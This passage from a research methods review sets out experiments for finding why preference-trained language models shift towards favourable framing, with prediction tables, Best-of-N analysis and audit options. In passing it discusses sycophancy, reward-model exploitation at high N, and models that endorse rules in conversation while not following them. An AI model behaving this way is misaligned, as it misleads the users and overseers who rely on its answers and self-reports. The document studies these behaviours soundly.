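More test questions cannot replace more training runs. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, makes this point about a study with one run per arm, where the margins of error reflected variation between test cases but not between runs. With 100,000 independent answers from one copy, the margin of error for that copy would be about 0.3 points, but a copy trained with another seed might still differ by five points.

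### Held-out topics and an analysis fixed in advance

The test should include some topics that are absent from the preference data. If the data cover surgery and house repairs, the investigator can also test the copies on exams and investments. A shift confined to surgery and repairs suggests that the copies learned how to word those facts, while a shift on every topic suggests a general tendency towards favourable framing.

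The effect on new topics will probably be smaller. In the study by Liu and colleagues, training on one set of survey questions also changed answers to questions outside it, but by less. The change levelled off once one group's opinions made up more than about 70% of the training examples. On questions that the training covered, all the methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, also tested models beyond their final training examples. Their models chose crews for imaginary trading ships, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They taught the charter through a large collection of documents, then trained the models on examples of the task that involved only five of the rules. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from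 26% to 37% in another, compared with controls trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. The charter-trained models and the controls all followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly.

Their other results suggest two precautions. When every example was compatible with both the charter and profit, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%. An error in a small part of a rebalanced data set could ruin a comparison, so the investigator should check exactly which pairs differ between arms. The two versions of the model behaved very differently but described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a framing test should count the frames in a model's answers rather than rely on asking the model which frame it prefers.

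With several arms, seeds and topics, investigators can usually find some comparison that supports the explanation they favour. They can guard against this by writing down the main measure, the test questions, the exclusions, the number of runs and each explanation's predictions before training begins. For example, they might commit to rejecting the rater explanation if frame balancing removes less than a quarter of the shift.

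In the study of the Bradley–Terry objective, researchers calculated where training should take their model and recorded a hash of the prediction, which would reveal any later change to it. With 1,024 comparisons, the trained model ended up 8 to 9 percentage points from the prediction and at least 34 points from both its starting probabilities and the true ones. The researchers could not forecast the effect of a single training update, but the same kind of calculation was almost exact once they knew which examples the update had used. An explanation that fits the results afterwards may therefore have had little power to predict them.

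A fixed plan also makes disappointing results harder to hide. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that carefully selected training examples would beat randomly selected ones by more than 2 points, but reported a difference of half a point.

### Best-of-N selection as a cheaper test

If a reward for the favourable frame caused the shift, optimising more strongly for that reward should usually produce a larger shift. Best-of-N selection, introduced in the section on user views, can test this without training the language model. The investigator calculates how often the selected answer uses the favourable frame when the reward model picks the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers from the SFT checkpoint.

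Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change:

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As in the first section, g marks the favourable frame. U is the answer's rank, the fraction of the SFT checkpoint's answers to that question that score no higher. This formula describes the selection itself, so it doesn't assume that training reaches an ideal optimum.

As N grows, the result depends more on the very highest-scoring answers, so the share using the favourable frame does not have to keep rising. For example, that frame might appear in 43% of the answers in the bottom half of the ranking, 60% of those between the middle and the top 5%, and 30% of those in the top 5%.

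| N | Favourable frame among selected answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 43% |
| 64 | 31% |

An investigator would predict a small favourable shift from N = 4 alone but a large unfavourable one from N = 64 alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also warns that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The investigator should therefore report the whole curve and read some of the answers selected at high N.

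If the curve stays flat, the shift probably needs an explanation other than the reward. If it rises, the investigator still has to separate the effect of the frame from that of whatever accompanies it. One way is to train separate reward models on the original, frame-balanced and length-matched pairs and compare their curves. This previews the full experiment and requires training only a few reward models. It can't show what the language model's own training adds, so it is best used to decide which arms of the full experiment are worth running.

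### What each cause predicts

The tables show the result expected from each design if one cause alone had produced the shift. The designs in the first table need no new preference data.

| Cause | Stage comparison | Opposed-interests users | Crossed system prompts | Supplied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Shift appears during SFT | Same direction for all users | Shift under both prompts | Shift remains |
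| Length | Shift appears where answers get longer | Same direction for all users | Shift under both prompts | Shift shrinks in one-sentence answers |
| Warmer tone | Shift appears where answers get warmer | Same direction, unless warmth depends on the user | Shift under both prompts | Shift shrinks in plain summaries |
| Sycophancy | Shift appears where sycophancy grows | Opposite directions for seller and buyer | Shift under both prompts | Shift only when the user shows a hope |
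| System prompt | No shift with one fixed prompt | Depends on the prompt | Shift follows the prompt, not the checkpoint | Shift follows the prompt |
| Greater knowledge | Shift at any stage | Same direction for all users | Shift under both prompts | Shift disappears |
| Sharpening | Shift at any stage, including RLVR | Existing differences widen | Shift under both prompts | Each fact moves further the way it leaned |
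| Labels or reward favour the frame | Shift appears during preference training | Same direction for all users | Shift under both prompts | Shift remains |

The last row covers raters, guidelines, AI judges and reward models. These four designs can't separate those causes, but the designs in the next table can.

| Cause | Length matching | Rewrites scored by the reward model | Direct rater test | Retraining |
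|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Shift remains | Equal scores | Even split | SFT checkpoint already has the shift |
| Length | Shift disappears | Equal scores at equal length | Even split | Length-matched arm removes the shift |
| Warmer tone | Shift remains | Equal scores at equal tone | Even split at equal tone | Shift survives both corrections |
| Sycophancy | Shift remains | Preferred frame depends on the user | Preferred frame depends on the user | Frame balancing may remove the shift |
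| System prompt | Shift remains | Equal scores | Even split | No arm has a shift under a fixed prompt |
| Greater knowledge | Shift remains | Equal scores | Even split | Shift in any arm that learns the facts |
| Sharpening | Shift remains | Equal scores, unless the reward favours familiar wording | Even split, or a win for familiar wording | Shift can survive frame balancing |
| Reward model's inherited bias | Shift remains | Favourable frame scores higher | Even split | Shift survives frame balancing |
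| AI judge | Shift remains | Favourable frame scores higher | People split evenly, but the judge doesn't | Frame balancing removes the shift |
| Written guidelines | Shift remains | Favourable frame scores higher | Favourable frame wins only with the relevant passage | Frame balancing removes the shift |
| Raters' taste in frames | Shift remains | Favourable frame scores higher | Favourable frame wins under bare instructions | Frame balancing removes the shift |

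Retraining alone gives the same result whether the shift came from AI judges, guidelines or raters' taste, so it needs to be paired with the direct rater test. That test shows what people prefer, but not whether their preference changed the model.

### What an outsider can conclude

Most auditors can't retrain a commercial model, but they can compare its base and chat versions if the developer has released both. Cho and Koshiyama made this comparison and describe their result as "causal-suggestive" within the model families they tested. The comparison can't show which part of post-training caused the difference.

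Comparing a base model with its tuned version is better for ruling causes out than for establishing them. Ho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model as judges of research proposals. Under the standard prompt, the base version recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the strong ones, and the tuned version recognised 19.2% and 92.8%. They conclude that instruction tuning is unlikely to be the only cause of the model's optimism. Similarly, if a base model already uses the favourable frame as often as its chat version, there is no framing shift to attribute to rater preferences.

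One prompt isn't enough to establish this, however, because the same two versions differed considerably under a stricter one. The base version recognised 98.7% of the weak proposals but only 3.4% of the strong ones, while the tuned version recognised 89.3% and 17.2%.

An auditor with only API access can still supply the facts, vary the user's interests, ask for answers of different lengths and change whatever part of the system prompt the company exposes. These tests can show that length or sycophancy doesn't explain a difference between two versions. The auditor can also recruit raters to compare rewrites. If the raters prefer the favourable frame, the rater explanation becomes more plausible, but the auditor still won't know how the developer's own data were labelled.

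An auditor with enough computing power can run the whole experiment on an open model with published SFT checkpoints and preference pairs. A positive result would show that such labels can cause a framing shift of a certain size, but it wouldn't show that they caused one in a commercial model trained on different data. Testing that requires the commercial model's developer to run at least the original, frame-balanced and random-control arms from the model's own SFT checkpoint, or to let someone else run them.
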